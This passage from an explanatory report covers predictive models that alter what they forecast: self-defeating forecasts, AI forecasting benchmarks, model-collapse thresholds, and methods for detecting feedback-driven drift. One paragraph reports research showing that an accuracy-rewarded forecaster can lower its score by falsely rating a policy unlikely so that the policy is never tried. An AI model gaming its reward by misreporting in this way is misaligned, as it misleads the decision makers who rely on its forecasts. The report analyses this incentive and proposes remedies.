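Above 62.5%, delaying more purchases appears to save more when judged by past sales, but saves less in practice. Trivedi and colleagues prove that a strategy undermines itself if other people's responses harm the agent by more than the strategy directly gains. These conditions assume most of the conclusion, so the proof explains how the problem works but doesn't show that it is common.

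Trivedi and colleagues reject the objection that a better model could predict the responses. They point to financial markets and epidemics, where decades of increasingly sophisticated modelling have failed because people react to forecasts. They also describe a regress, in which the agent has to model the sellers' model of the agent, and so on, until it stops and treats the sellers as fixed.

The ticket example suggests that the objection is stronger than they allow. An agent that delayed 10% of its purchases and then 20% would see discounts of $36.80 and $33.60. A straight line through those two points gives the correct discount for every other share, so the agent would then delay 62.5% and save exactly what it expected. A gradual launch thus reveals the sellers' response, which was missing from the old data. The regress doesn't have to be endless either, because a forecast can sometimes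 settle at a balance point that already includes people's reactions, as with Simon's published election forecasts.

This approach fails when the response changes abruptly. If sellers stopped offering last-minute discounts once 40% of purchases came late, the first two observations would not reveal it. A balance point can also be very hard to find when many parties respond, and systems that learn from each other can become chaotic, which makes detailed long-range prediction impossible.

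The evidence from markets is also of limited generality, because traders compete to use up any pattern that would let them predict prices at a profit, and most people who respond to a new technology have no such motive. Some responses are easy to foresee. Trivedi and colleagues cite work on electricity grids which found that automated devices reacting to the same price signal could all switch on and then off together. They accept that such adaptations may be "predictable in kind", even if the details are uncertain. Their argument therefore shows a limit of learning from past data alone, but it doesn't show that a better model with data from its own use would fail.

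However, better prediction may not produce a better outcome. If many rival agents buy the tickets, each customer saves by waiting as long as any discount remains. So every agent waits, and the average saving falls to $8, even though all the agents could have forecast this perfectly. This example supports the paper's main proposal, to design agents and institutions for cooperation, more than its doubts about prediction.

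### AI forecasters that people follow

In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records of forecasting public events. The institute warns that its human forecasts date from 2024, so it has to adjust for differences between the questions. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives later scores of 68.8 for the best AI and 68.9 for a typical superforecaster, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

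A separate tournament supports the comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain.

These tests measure accuracy when hardly anyone acts on the forecasts. As Lucas argued about economic models, a good record under those conditions doesn't show what would happen if governments relied on the forecasts. Accuracy would fall where the forecasts were self-defeating, but it could rise where they were self-fulfilling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's law, the forecast of steady growth in the number of components on a chip. The industry adopted it as a shared plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

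**Copied forecasts.** Accuracy could also fall because the forecasters lose an independent source of information. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where the price of a bet indicates how likely traders think an event is. Dominus (2026) points out in *The copier line* that forecasters receive this price with the question. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the market price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

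Suppose the true chance of an event is 40%, and so is the market price. An AI estimates 50% from its own research but gives the price 80% of the weight, so it forecasts 42%. If traders then start to copy the AI, the price becomes 42% and the AI's next forecast is 43.6%. As this repeats, both move towards 50%. The AI's forecasts get worse even though its research does not, because the price now reflects those forecasts and no longer corrects the error in the research.

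AI forecasters may already be using up some profitable patterns in these markets. In July 2026, Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported a company founder's account of an AI that had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had taken most of the easy money and similar AIs were competing for the rest. This is one person's account, and it describes a fall in profit, not in accuracy. Such trading would normally make market prices more accurate.

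It is harder to establish whether market prices influence the events they predict. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) notes that donors, journalists and campaigns respond to polls, news and debates as well as prices, all at the same time, and that existing research can't yet separate the effect of the prices. Studies of the effects of AI forecasts would face the same problem.

**Conditional forecasts.** Governments that act on forecasts need conditional ones, which predict what would happen under each policy, like the paired forecasts in the Covid-19 example. AI seems weaker at these. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought that the systems still trailed the best superforecasters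 in November 2026. The institute is now testing them on a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

If developers reward an AI for accuracy, it might have a reason not to make good conditional forecasts even when it can. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that the usual scoring methods don't reliably reward correct forecasts when the forecasts influence the decision. Suppose programme A has a 60% chance of meeting an employment target and programme B has a 5% chance. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the government chooses A, and the expected squared error is 0.24. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 1% chance, the government chooses B, and the expected error falls to about 0.05. The false forecast about A isn't penalised because nobody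 tries A. One of the paper's remedies is to tie part of the forecaster's reward to how well the chosen policy turns out.

### A critical level of dependence on AI

Two papers from 2026 claim to find a threshold in people's use of AI. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, derive theirs from a game in which pairs of people produce something together, such as a report. Each person can do their half by hand, leave it to AI or do nothing. The value of AI work is

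a = b − mx

where b is the value of human work, x is the share of people who use AI and m is the strength of model collapse. In one of their examples, b is 4.5, the effort of human work costs 2 and using AI costs 1.5. The critical value of m is then 1. Below it, everyone ends up using AI. Above it, some people go back to working by hand.

If m is 2, half the people use AI. Each user saves 0.5 in effort but makes the joint product worth 0.5 less to themselves and 0.5 less to their partner. The average person's net benefit falls from 2.5 without AI to 2.25 with it. Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always makes people worse off on average when such a mixture of AI and human work is stable. The loss is close to 0.5 both just below the threshold and just above it, so there is no collapse at the threshold itself.

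The threshold follows from the assumptions, chiefly that AI gets worse as more people use it. Baumann and colleagues don't estimate m from data. So far, AI has improved while its use has grown, although it might have improved faster with less AI text on the web.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, make a more dramatic claim. They say that a healthy balance between people and AI becomes unstable once dependence on AI passes a critical level. Their model follows human ability H, the quality of shared data Q and the capability of AI M. Dependence on AI, u, runs from 0 to 1. Without outside help such as education or data curation, and with all the constants set to 1, the rates of change are

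- human ability: (1 − u) − uH
- data quality: H − uM
- AI capability: Q − uM

Setting all three to zero gives a single balance point for each u above zero, with H = Q = (1 − u)/u and M = (1 − u)/u².

| Dependence on AI (u) | Human ability and data quality | AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The balance point worsens steadily as u rises, but the system still returns to it after a small disturbance. This is true for every u above zero and any positive constants. Wu and colleagues describe the change at their critical level as a "transcritical bifurcation", in which two balance points meet and exchange stability. These equations have only one balance point, so they can't produce such a bifurcation. In their simulation, Wu and colleagues place the critical level where the slope of the data-quality curve changes fastest.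 In the equations above, this happens at the lowest u plotted, so the critical level would depend on where the graph begins.

The model produces a decline because Wu and colleagues assume that relying on AI reduces human ability, and that AI text harms both the data and later models. They describe the model as conceptual and not validated, and suggest testing it by looking for a sharp change as dependence grows. The equations treat reliance on AI (u) as fixed. If people instead relied on AI more as their ability (H) fell, the system could have two balance points, as in the bank run, and a real threshold could appear.

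## How to tell whether the model caused its own failure

The papers at the end of the last section assume that heavier use of AI causes the decline they describe. With a real model, somebody has to check whether accuracy has fallen and whether use of the model caused the fall. A log of forecasts and outcomes is often enough to show a fall, but showing that the model caused it usually requires comparing cases where people used the predictions with cases where they didn't.

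### Detecting a fall in accuracy

Suppose a chain of 200 shops has a model that forecasts how many products each shop will run out of next week. On its training data, the forecasts were off by 4 products on average. The second row of this table shows the average error in the first eight weeks of use.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
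| Running total (CUSUM) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Giacomini and Rossi (2006), in a European Central Bank working paper, define a forecast breakdown as a significant worsening of a model's errors compared with its errors on the data used to fit it. Their test subtracts the old average error from each new error, which here gives 0, 1, −1, 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3. The mean difference is 1.75, and its standard error, a measure of how much the mean would vary by chance, is about 0.59, so the ratio of the two is 3.0. If the model's accuracy hadn't changed, the ratio would exceed about 1.6 only 5% of the time in a long series, so this looks like a breakdown.

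The full test also allows for errors that are correlated from week to week, and in practice it would need more than eight weeks of data. A model normally does somewhat worse on new data than on its training data, even when nothing in the shops has changed, because training fits it partly to chance patterns.

If the chain repeated such a test every week, it would sooner or later get a false alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) monitor is better suited to continuous checking. Each week it adds the amount by which the error exceeds a tolerated level, here 5, and it never goes below zero:

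Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + errorₜ − 5)

If the chain sets the alarm to go off at a total above 6, the alarm goes off in week 7, three weeks after the errors began to rise. No single week looks extreme, but the small excesses add up. A lower limit would set off the alarm earlier but also cause more false alarms.

The trade-off between false alarms and missed changes can be severe. *What Changed?* (2026) tested common drift detectors on simulated data streams. Two of them, DDM and EDDM, gave false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, avoided false alarms only at a setting that missed every change in one of the streams. Even after adjustment, the detectors that monitor a model's errors raised alarms when only the inputs had changed and retraining was the wrong response.

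**Delayed outcomes.** A monitor can count only the outcomes it already has, and these may be misleading. Suppose 10 of every 100 two-year loans default, spread evenly over the two years. After one year, the bank knows of five defaults and no completed repayments, so a monitor that counted only finished loans would report a default rate of 100%. The bank can avoid this by comparing loans of the same age. After one year, five defaults per 100 loans would be normal and ten would be a warning, but the bank still has to wait that year to find out.

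### When clinicians act on the predictions

Treatment also makes monitoring harder because it changes the outcomes used to check the model's predictions. One solution is to monitor only untreated patients. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) develops a CUSUM (cumulative sum) method for doing so. The method works if the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, or if any bias from missing information stays constant over time.

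The method can become slower as clinicians trust the model more. Suppose 100 patients a month have a predicted risk of about 70%, and the monitor needs 60 untreated patients from this group to detect a change. It will have enough after two months if clinicians treat 70 of every 100, but only after a year if they treat 95.

In the simulations, trust delayed detection substantially when risk changed most among high-risk patients, whom staff mostly treated. Trust made little difference when risk changed equally among the patients with the lowest and highest risks. Ansari and colleagues describe a general loss of effectiveness as trust grows, which is a broader claim than these results support.

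Retraining also delayed the alarm in Feng and colleagues' simulations, by 80 patients at the median after a large change. After a small change, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, often because retraining had already corrected the model. A late alarm is less of a concern when the model has already been corrected.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared several monitors for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. A monitor that ignored the effects of treatment raised an alarm fastest when risk changed for all patients, but was among the slowest in other cases. It was fastest in the first case partly because the recorded positive predictive value had already dropped when staff began using the model.

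In another simulation, a hospital decided partly at random who got a follow-up appointment. Since the hospital knew each patient's chance of follow-up, it could correct for the differences between the groups. For example, a patient who had a 20% chance of the treatment they received counted as five patients. Randomising sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, because there were more of them to observe, but slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up.

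### Holdout groups

A holdout group can identify the cause of a fall in accuracy, which none of these monitors can do. The group consists of randomly chosen cases in which the model's prediction is recorded but nobody acts on it. On average, outside events affect these cases as much as the others.

Suppose the chain hides the forecasts from the managers of 40 randomly chosen shops. Some months later, the average error in the other 160 shops has risen from 4 to 10. The chain can look for the cause by comparing those shops with the 40 holdout shops.

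| Cause of the rise | Error in the 160 shops that use the forecasts | Error in the 40 holdout shops |
|---|---|---|
| Managers act on the forecasts | 10 | 4 |
| Demand changes everywhere | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 7 |

In the last row, outside events explain half of the rise and the use of the forecasts explains the other half.

The chain should compare the number of shortages as well as the errors. If the shops that use the forecasts have fewer shortages than the holdout shops, their managers are preventing shortages and the model only appears to be failing. If they have more, acting on the forecasts is causing harm.

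**How many cases.** If errors typically vary by 3 products between shops, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.5 between these two groups. A true difference of 6 would be obvious, but one of 0.5 would be easy to miss. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula for a related test, in which a developer assigns yes-or-no predictions at random and checks whether the outcomes differ. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is

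N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them. Rates of 50% and 30% require about 46 cases per group, while 10% and 9% require about 6,600. For planning, these numbers are too low. They are the sizes at which the expected result just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases.

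Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried the test on data from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data, but so slightly that the test detected the effect in only 52% of runs with samples of 100,000. They found no significant effect in the women's data, but there may still have been one, because the test compares averages and could miss effects that go in opposite directions for different users.

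*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. To keep the effects of this treatment out of the training data, doctors would give a holdout group of women the usual care without a score, and the developers would train the next version on those women's records.

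These women would lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a holdout group can still be the ethical choice because it limits the harm from poor predictions to its members, while the alternatives make the score less accurate for everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm grows with the population to the power of 2/3, so a population eight times as large has four times the harm, or half as much per person. The argument is weakest for warnings that prevent deaths within hours, because withholding even a few could be fatal. For models that give such warnings, the causal correction for prevented outcomes may be the better option, despite its untestable assumptions.

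Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a holdout group, because the score influenced who went untreated. They are therefore mostly patients rated low-risk.

### Spillovers and comparisons between places or periods

A holdout group can give the wrong answer if acting on predictions in one place affects another. Suppose all 200 shops share a supplier. The managers who see shortage warnings order extra stock, which prevents many of the predicted shortages but empties the supplier's warehouse. The holdout shops then can't restock and have many more shortages than forecast. Errors rise in both groups, as they would if demand had changed, even though the managers' response to the forecasts caused both rises.

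One group has fewer shortages than forecast and the other has more. This is a clue that the model caused its own failure, because a general change in demand would probably have moved both groups in the same direction. But if the warehouse ran so low that nobody received their extra orders, shortages would rise everywhere, and the direction of the errors would no longer distinguish the two causes.

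Shared training data can cause spillovers too. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this "symbiosis bias". They analysed an experiment that randomly assigned whole countries to either a large recommender system's old algorithm or a new one that promoted recently published content more. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, users engaged more with recently published content where users' tastes had overlapped more with those in countries that got the new one. This suggests that the old algorithm was learning from data that the new one had generated. The overlap wasn't randomly assigned, so other similarities between countries may explain part of the pattern.

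Training each algorithm only on its own users' data would reduce this bias, but both would have less data and might get worse by different amounts. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) adds that complete isolation is often infeasible. Another remedy is to randomise groups that have little contact with each other. For example, the chain could hide the forecasts from every shop that a particular warehouse supplies. But if it had ten warehouses, it would be comparing ten units instead of 200, so chance differences would matter much more.

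A company can also switch the model on and off for everyone in alternating periods. This prevents spillovers between groups, but effects can carry over into the next period. In the shops, extra stock ordered during a week with forecasts would still be on the shelves the next week, when the forecasts are off.

Often nobody has run a randomised experiment, but the model's effect can be estimated by comparing places that used it more with places that used it less. Suppose managers act on 80% of forecasts in the north and 20% in the south, and errors rise by 9 in the north and 6 in the south. If each percentage point of use adds the same number of errors, the extra 60 points in the north added 3. The 20 points in the south therefore added 1, and the other 5 would have occurred without the model.

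This calculation assumes that the two regions would otherwise have changed equally. That may be false if northern managers rely on the forecasts because their demand is less stable. Checking whether the two regions' errors moved together before the chain introduced the model would help, but it can't rule out a difference that began later. The calculation also assumes a steady response, so it would mislead if feedback became strong only past a threshold.

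### Small random changes to predictions

Some systems' predictions are hard to switch off because other software depends on them. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes instead adding a little random noise to each prediction and measuring whether it affects the model's next prediction. The noise is unrelated to anything else, so it can affect the next prediction only through feedback.

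Suppose the chain also forecasts weekly rice sales. It raises a random half of its published forecasts by 2 bags and lowers the rest by 2, a difference of 4 bags. If the next forecasts are 1.2 bags higher on average in the raised half, then each extra bag in a published forecast adds 1.2 / 4 = 0.3 bags to the next one. Rain would affect both halves equally, so it would not distort this estimate as it did when the swimming pool estimated its feedback from three forecasts.

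The precision depends on the size of the noise and the number of predictions. If the next forecasts vary by about 10 bags for other reasons and the chain makes 10,000 forecasts, the standard error is 10 / (2 × √10,000), or 0.05. With half the noise, the chain would need four times as many forecasts for the same precision. The pool publishes only one forecast a week, so the method would be far too slow there. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out that adding more noise makes the published predictions worse.

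Noise also can't reveal an effect that is the same for every prediction. If managers order five more bags whenever they see a forecast, whatever its value, orders rise equally whether the noise raised or lowered the forecast. The method can miss spillovers for the same reason, since an empty warehouse affects both groups. Small changes may also fail to show a sudden reaction that starts at a higher forecast, like the bank run. Wager and colleagues can include such a jump in their analysis, but only if they know where to look and some predictions fall near it.

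They developed the method because a search engine's classifier was about to be connected more closely to other predictive systems, which might have created harmful feedback loops. Their pilot study added artificial feedback to about 50,000 records from the search engine's logs, and the method recovered the feedback's general shape. The artificial feedback didn't follow the method's assumptions exactly, so the test was fairly demanding. But the pilot added the noise and the feedback to old records, so it doesn't show how well the method works in a live system.

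### The CheckerBoard detector

The CheckerBoard detector changes the predictions much more. It temporarily replaces them with a fixed pattern and regularly reverses that pattern. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed it for continuous streams of data, in which predictions may change what kinds of cases arrive later.

Suppose a video site divides visitors by age. For the first 1,000 visits, it predicts that visitors under 40 want sport and that older visitors don't. For the next 1,000, it predicts the opposite. If sports fans come back more often when the site offers them sport, young sports fans will make up a growing share of visits during the first period, and older sports fans will during the second. An outside trend, such as a growing interest in sport among young people, is unlikely to reverse whenever the predictions do.

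The detector compares the last 100 cases in each period with the first 100. It then tests whether cases of a given type became more common where the pattern predicted them correctly than where it predicted them wrongly.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. It detected weaker feedback when the periods were longer, and sudden outside changes rarely caused errors unless they came more often than the pattern reversed. When there was no feedback, the method still detected some in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. They consider this low, but the upper end is far above the 1% expected from their significance level.

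ADWIN, a standard drift detector, found feedback more reliably than CheckerBoard when paired with a model that caused drift, but ADWIN can't distinguish drift caused by the model from drift caused by something else. DDM, which detects drift from rising errors, never found the feedback, because the feedback made the model more accurate. An error monitor would also miss a model that became more accurate by steering its environment.

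The detector also worked almost perfectly on real water-quality and loan records with simulated feedback, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed on credit card records in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. It performed poorly when an ordinary model handled many of the cases, because once that model had brought the data to a stable state, there was no change to detect.

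Gower-Winter and colleagues have not tested the detector in a live system. The detector has to give many deliberately wrong predictions, which might be acceptable for video recommendations but not for sepsis warnings.

### A record of predictions and actions

All these methods are easier to use if the organisation has recorded what people did with each prediction. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, use the term "AI-shaped trajectories" for series of data that a model has influenced through people's actions. They propose storing the circumstances of each prediction together with the data. For the rice forecast in the first section, a record might look like this:

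| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Stock model 3, trained in March |
| Forecast | Rice will run out in six days |
| Policy | Order more if rice will run out before the next delivery |
| Action | Manager orders 60 bags |
| Context | Next delivery in eight days; manager could have overruled the policy |
| Outcome | No shortage; 20 bags left when the delivery arrives |

Without such a record, a stable process can look the same as a volatile one that people keep steady. For example, two shops might each start with 40 bags of rice and have 40 at the end of each of the next four days.

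| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at closing, both shops | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Bags delivered to shop A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Bags delivered to shop B | 50 | 60 | 5 | 5 |

Shop A sells 30 bags every day. Shop B's sales vary between 5 and 60, but the chain uses a good forecast to match deliveries to sales. A model trained only on the closing stock would learn that the two shops are equally stable. If the chain stopped using the forecasts and sent each shop 30 bags a day, shop A would still have enough, but shop B would be 10 bags short on the second day.

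Keeping the record is partly an organisational problem, because forecasts, decisions and outcomes are often stored in separate systems. Xie and colleagues leave open how detailed the record should be, and they have not tested their proposal. They warn that a record can't by itself show what an action achieved. If a shop orders more rice after every warning, its record contains no case of a warning without an extra order. The shop could add such cases by randomly skipping a few extra orders, ideally for products whose shortage would do little harm.

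## Whether a model's failure can warn decision makers in time

The methods in the last section can show that a model has damaged its own accuracy, but mostly after the damage is done. A model's errors would be more useful if they also gave notice of trouble that people could still avoid. The argument that they can do this has five premises:

1. The model was accurate before, so there is a normal level of error to compare with.
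2. Its errors change when the system it predicts starts to behave differently.
3. They change before the harm is done, or while people can still reverse it.
4. People can tell the change from chance and from successful prevention.
5. Somebody is able and willing to act on it.

The argument works only if all five conditions hold. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, the argument would work in only about a third of cases.

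### Where the argument breaks down

| Case | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| A trading signal tested on headlines its language model had already read about | The model was never as accurate as it looked, so a later drop reveals nothing about the market |
| The radiotherapy model | The harm makes the predictions more accurate |
| Portfolio insurance in 1987 | The fall took a day |
| Warnings that prompt effective treatment | Success produces the same errors as a bad model |
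| Mortgage ratings at Moody's | Committees noticed odd ratings and adjusted them by hand |
| The swimming pool's crowd forecast | Nothing, if people start to follow the forecast slowly enough |

A warning can also come late because outcomes take time to appear. American subprime loans made in 2004 defaulted within two years more than twice as often as a standard model predicted. That figure was not complete until the end of 2006, when lenders had already made the loans of 2005 and 2006, for which the model was even further off. An investor who compared loans of the same age would have seen part of the gap sooner.

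The argument that a model's failure can warn decision makers in time is strongest when conditions change slowly and outcomes arrive quickly. The best reason to think errors can give advance warning in such cases is mathematical.

### Critical slowing down

The swimming pool recovered more slowly from disturbances near its threshold. This is called critical slowing down, and it happens because the forces that pull a system back into balance get weaker. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) reviews its use in warning of abrupt changes in the climate, where the most common methods are based on it.

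A short calculation shows how large the effect is at the pool. As before, last week's attendance becomes the forecast, and each extra visitor in the forecast keeps k people at home. Suppose chance events, such as the weather, move attendance by an amount with variance s, which is their average squared size. They leave the next forecast some distance d from its balance point. A week later, the old disturbance has shrunk to k times its size and a new one has arrived, so the variance of d satisfies

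V = k²V + s, which gives V = s / (1 − k²)

The forecast error is the new chance event minus (1 + k) times d. Its variance is therefore

(1 + k)² × s / (1 − k²) + s = 2s / (1 − k)

| k | Variance of the forecast error | Typical error if chance events move attendance by 30 people | Weeks until half of a disturbance has faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4s | 60 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 20s | 134 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 40s | 190 | 13.5 |

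The variance grows fivefold as k rises from 0.5 to 0.9, before the retrained forecasts become unstable at k = 1. If the share of visitors who follow the forecast rises by one percentage point a week, k takes 32 weeks to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and another eight to reach 1. The pool's managers would have about two months' warning if they spotted the larger errors at once.

**Correlation over time.** A second sign of slow recovery is that each observation resembles the one before. Du Plessis and colleagues give the standard formula for the correlation between neighbouring observations:

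φ = e^(−αΔ)

Here α is the rate of recovery and Δ is the time between observations. With weekly data, φ is about 0.5 if α is 0.7 and about 0.9 if α is 0.1. φ approaches 1 as α falls to zero.

At the pool, though, a busy Saturday leads to a high forecast, which makes the next Saturday quiet. The correlation between one week's attendance and the next week's is −k, so it moves towards −1 as k approaches 1. A monitor that only looked for a correlation rising to 1 would wrongly indicate that the risk of failure was falling.

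**Self-fulfilling forecasts.** If a nightclub publishes a forecast in the same way, but people like crowds, each extra guest in the forecast attracts another k guests. The same algebra gives an error variance of 2s / (1 + k). As k rises from 0.5 to 0.95, this falls from 1.33s to 1.03s, so the forecasts get slightly better, while the variance of attendance rises from 1.33s to 10.3s. At k = 1, attendance no longer tends to return to its usual level. Growing errors can therefore warn of a threshold when feedback is self-defeating, but when it is self-fulfilling, decision makers also have to monitor the outcomes.

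### Jumps without warning and warnings without jumps

According to Du Plessis and colleagues, methods based on critical slowing down need four conditions, which their users don't always state:

- The system passes slowly through a threshold at which a stable balance point loses its stability.
- Chance disturbances are small and have a simple pattern.
- The data are good enough, and frequent enough, to measure the speed of recovery.
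- The system is already fairly close to the threshold, and conditions keep changing slowly in the same direction.

The forecast bank run from earlier in the report violates the first condition, because nobody reacts to a forecast of 20% or less. As ordinary withdrawals rise from 5% to 20%, every small disturbance still disappears within a week, so the variance stays the same until the lower balance point vanishes.

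A chance disturbance can also make a system collapse while its balance point still exists. When ordinary withdrawals are 5%, only a forecast above 27.5% starts a run, so a disturbance would have to add more than 22.5 percentage points. When they are 15%, the critical forecast is 22.5%, and just over 7.5 points would be enough. A false rumour could add that much in any week. No trend in earlier data would show which week, so at best somebody could estimate the probability.

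A third kind of jump happens when a system's balance point moves too fast for the system to keep up, even though that point never becomes unstable. Similarly, a waiter can carry a full glass across a room slowly but will spill it by setting off too suddenly, though the glass is equally stable everywhere in the room. Fast change can also carry a system past an ordinary threshold before anyone has collected enough data. If a newspaper article raised the share of people who follow the pool's forecast from 40% to 88% in a week, k would rise from 0.5 to 1.1 in that week.

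More changeable weather can cause a false alarm. If typical disturbances grew from 30 people to 67 while k stayed at 0.5, the pool's error variance would rise from 4s to 20s. Checking the correlation would help, because it would stay at −0.5 instead of moving to −0.9. But a correlation of −0.5 estimated from a year of weekly data has a standard error of about 0.12. That is precise enough to distinguish −0.5 from −0.9 if k stays constant all year, but k changes when the pool is approaching a threshold.

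### How well current methods work

*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) addresses one source of false alarms. Near a threshold, variance should rise faster and faster, in proportion to a negative power of the remaining distance. For example, the pool's variance, 2s / (1 − k), doubles each time the distance between k and 1 halves. Masuda's method, TIPMOC, fits both such a curve and a straight line to the variances measured so far. It raises an alarm when the curve fits much better than the line three times in a row.

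In simulations of five systems with a threshold, some tested under several conditions, TIPMOC raised an alarm in 93% to 100% of runs. It raised no alarms in 200 runs of two systems without a threshold. In one of these two, the variance rose steadily because the disturbances grew, and the usual measure of an upward trend was higher than in any of the systems with a threshold. Rising variance alone is therefore poor evidence of a threshold.

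TIPMOC was much worse at locating the threshold. Its estimate was off by at most 10% of the range studied in 21% to 91% of the runs with an alarm, depending on the system. In the main example, estimates made at early alarms tended to put the threshold closer than it was.

The method also needs a lot of data. Masuda calculated each variance from 100 observations, and the rules require at least ten variances before an alarm. With one observation a week, the pool would need 19 years of data before an alarm was possible, although calculating the variances from overlapping periods would shorten this. A website that makes thousands of predictions an hour would not have this problem. Masuda did not apply TIPMOC to real data, because there is still little experimental evidence that variance grows near real thresholds as the theory predicts.

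*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) describes TipPFN, a neural network trained on about 3.7 million simulated tasks. A user can give it example episodes from the system in question, with the distance to the threshold marked. The table compares average AUROCs for distinguishing episodes that approach a transition from those that don't.

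| Test systems | Rising variance | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five realistic simulations with a slow loss of stability | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Four simulations with transitions caused by fast change | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Three sets of real observations | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| All 15 systems, including three like the training data | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

On average, rising variance does little better than chance. TipPFN is clearly better, but most of its advantage depends on the examples, and an organisation that runs a hospital model or a stock forecast rarely has two records of the same system approaching collapse. TipPFN's results on real observations also vary widely. With two examples, it scored 0.83 on the extinction of water-flea populations but 0.51 on recordings of brain activity before epileptic seizures, where none of the methods tested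 did much better than chance.

TipPFN outperformed the simpler methods in the simulations partly because it received extra variables with information about the changing conditions that they did not. None of these test systems contained a predictive model that people act on, so the results show what is possible in systems with thresholds generally. The methods still need testing on failures that a predictive model causes itself.

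### Systems that fail before they detect a change

A detector needs time to collect evidence, and a fragile system may fail before then. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) studied this with four simulated walking and running robots. Each had a "world model", a separate program that predicted the robot's next sensor readings. After 300 normal steps, Hong gradually distorted the readings and checked whether a rise in the world model's errors triggered an alarm.

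Every type of detector had a sharp threshold for the rate of drift, above which it almost always raised an alarm and below which it treated the distortion as normal variation. The threshold depended on the detector, the normal level of noise and the robot. Larger and more accurate world models did not lower it, because the detectors compared new errors with each model's own normal errors.

The one-legged robot often fell before the detectors raised an alarm. At a moderate rate of drift it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Stronger drift produced such obvious errors that the alarm came in time, so the dangerous range was moderate drift. This robot was fragile and fell in about half of the runs even with almost no drift. Lowering the alarm level isn't an easy solution, because the detectors raised false alarms for another robot in 12% to 44%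 of runs with practically no drift.

No detector flagged a distortion that rose and fell in a regular cycle. Hong concludes that the errors contain no information about such drift. This conclusion may be too strong, because the cyclical drift was also much smaller than the steady drift. At the same setting, the steady drift grew to 700 times the cyclical drift's maximum by the end of a run.

Cycles can still hide a failure because positive and negative errors cancel. When the pool's forecasts alternate between 108 and 781 people, each forecast is off by 673, first too low and then too high. The average error is zero, so a monitor has to use absolute errors.

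Someone else distorted the sensors on Hong's robots, so the shift came from outside, but the problem of detecting failure in time is the same when a model causes the shift. In the bank run, the forecast misses by 3, 9, 27 and 21 percentage points in four successive weeks. It is then correct again because everyone who was going to panic has done so. A monitor that averages errors over a quarter would react after the run, and one that started after the run would show an accurate model.

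A slow decline can also go unnoticed if a model is compared only with its own recent performance. Suppose its errors grow by 3% a month and an alarm goes off when they are 20% higher than in the previous quarter. Errors rise only about 9% each quarter, so the alarm never goes off, even though they double in two years. Comparing them with a fixed early period avoids this.

### How many alarms are true

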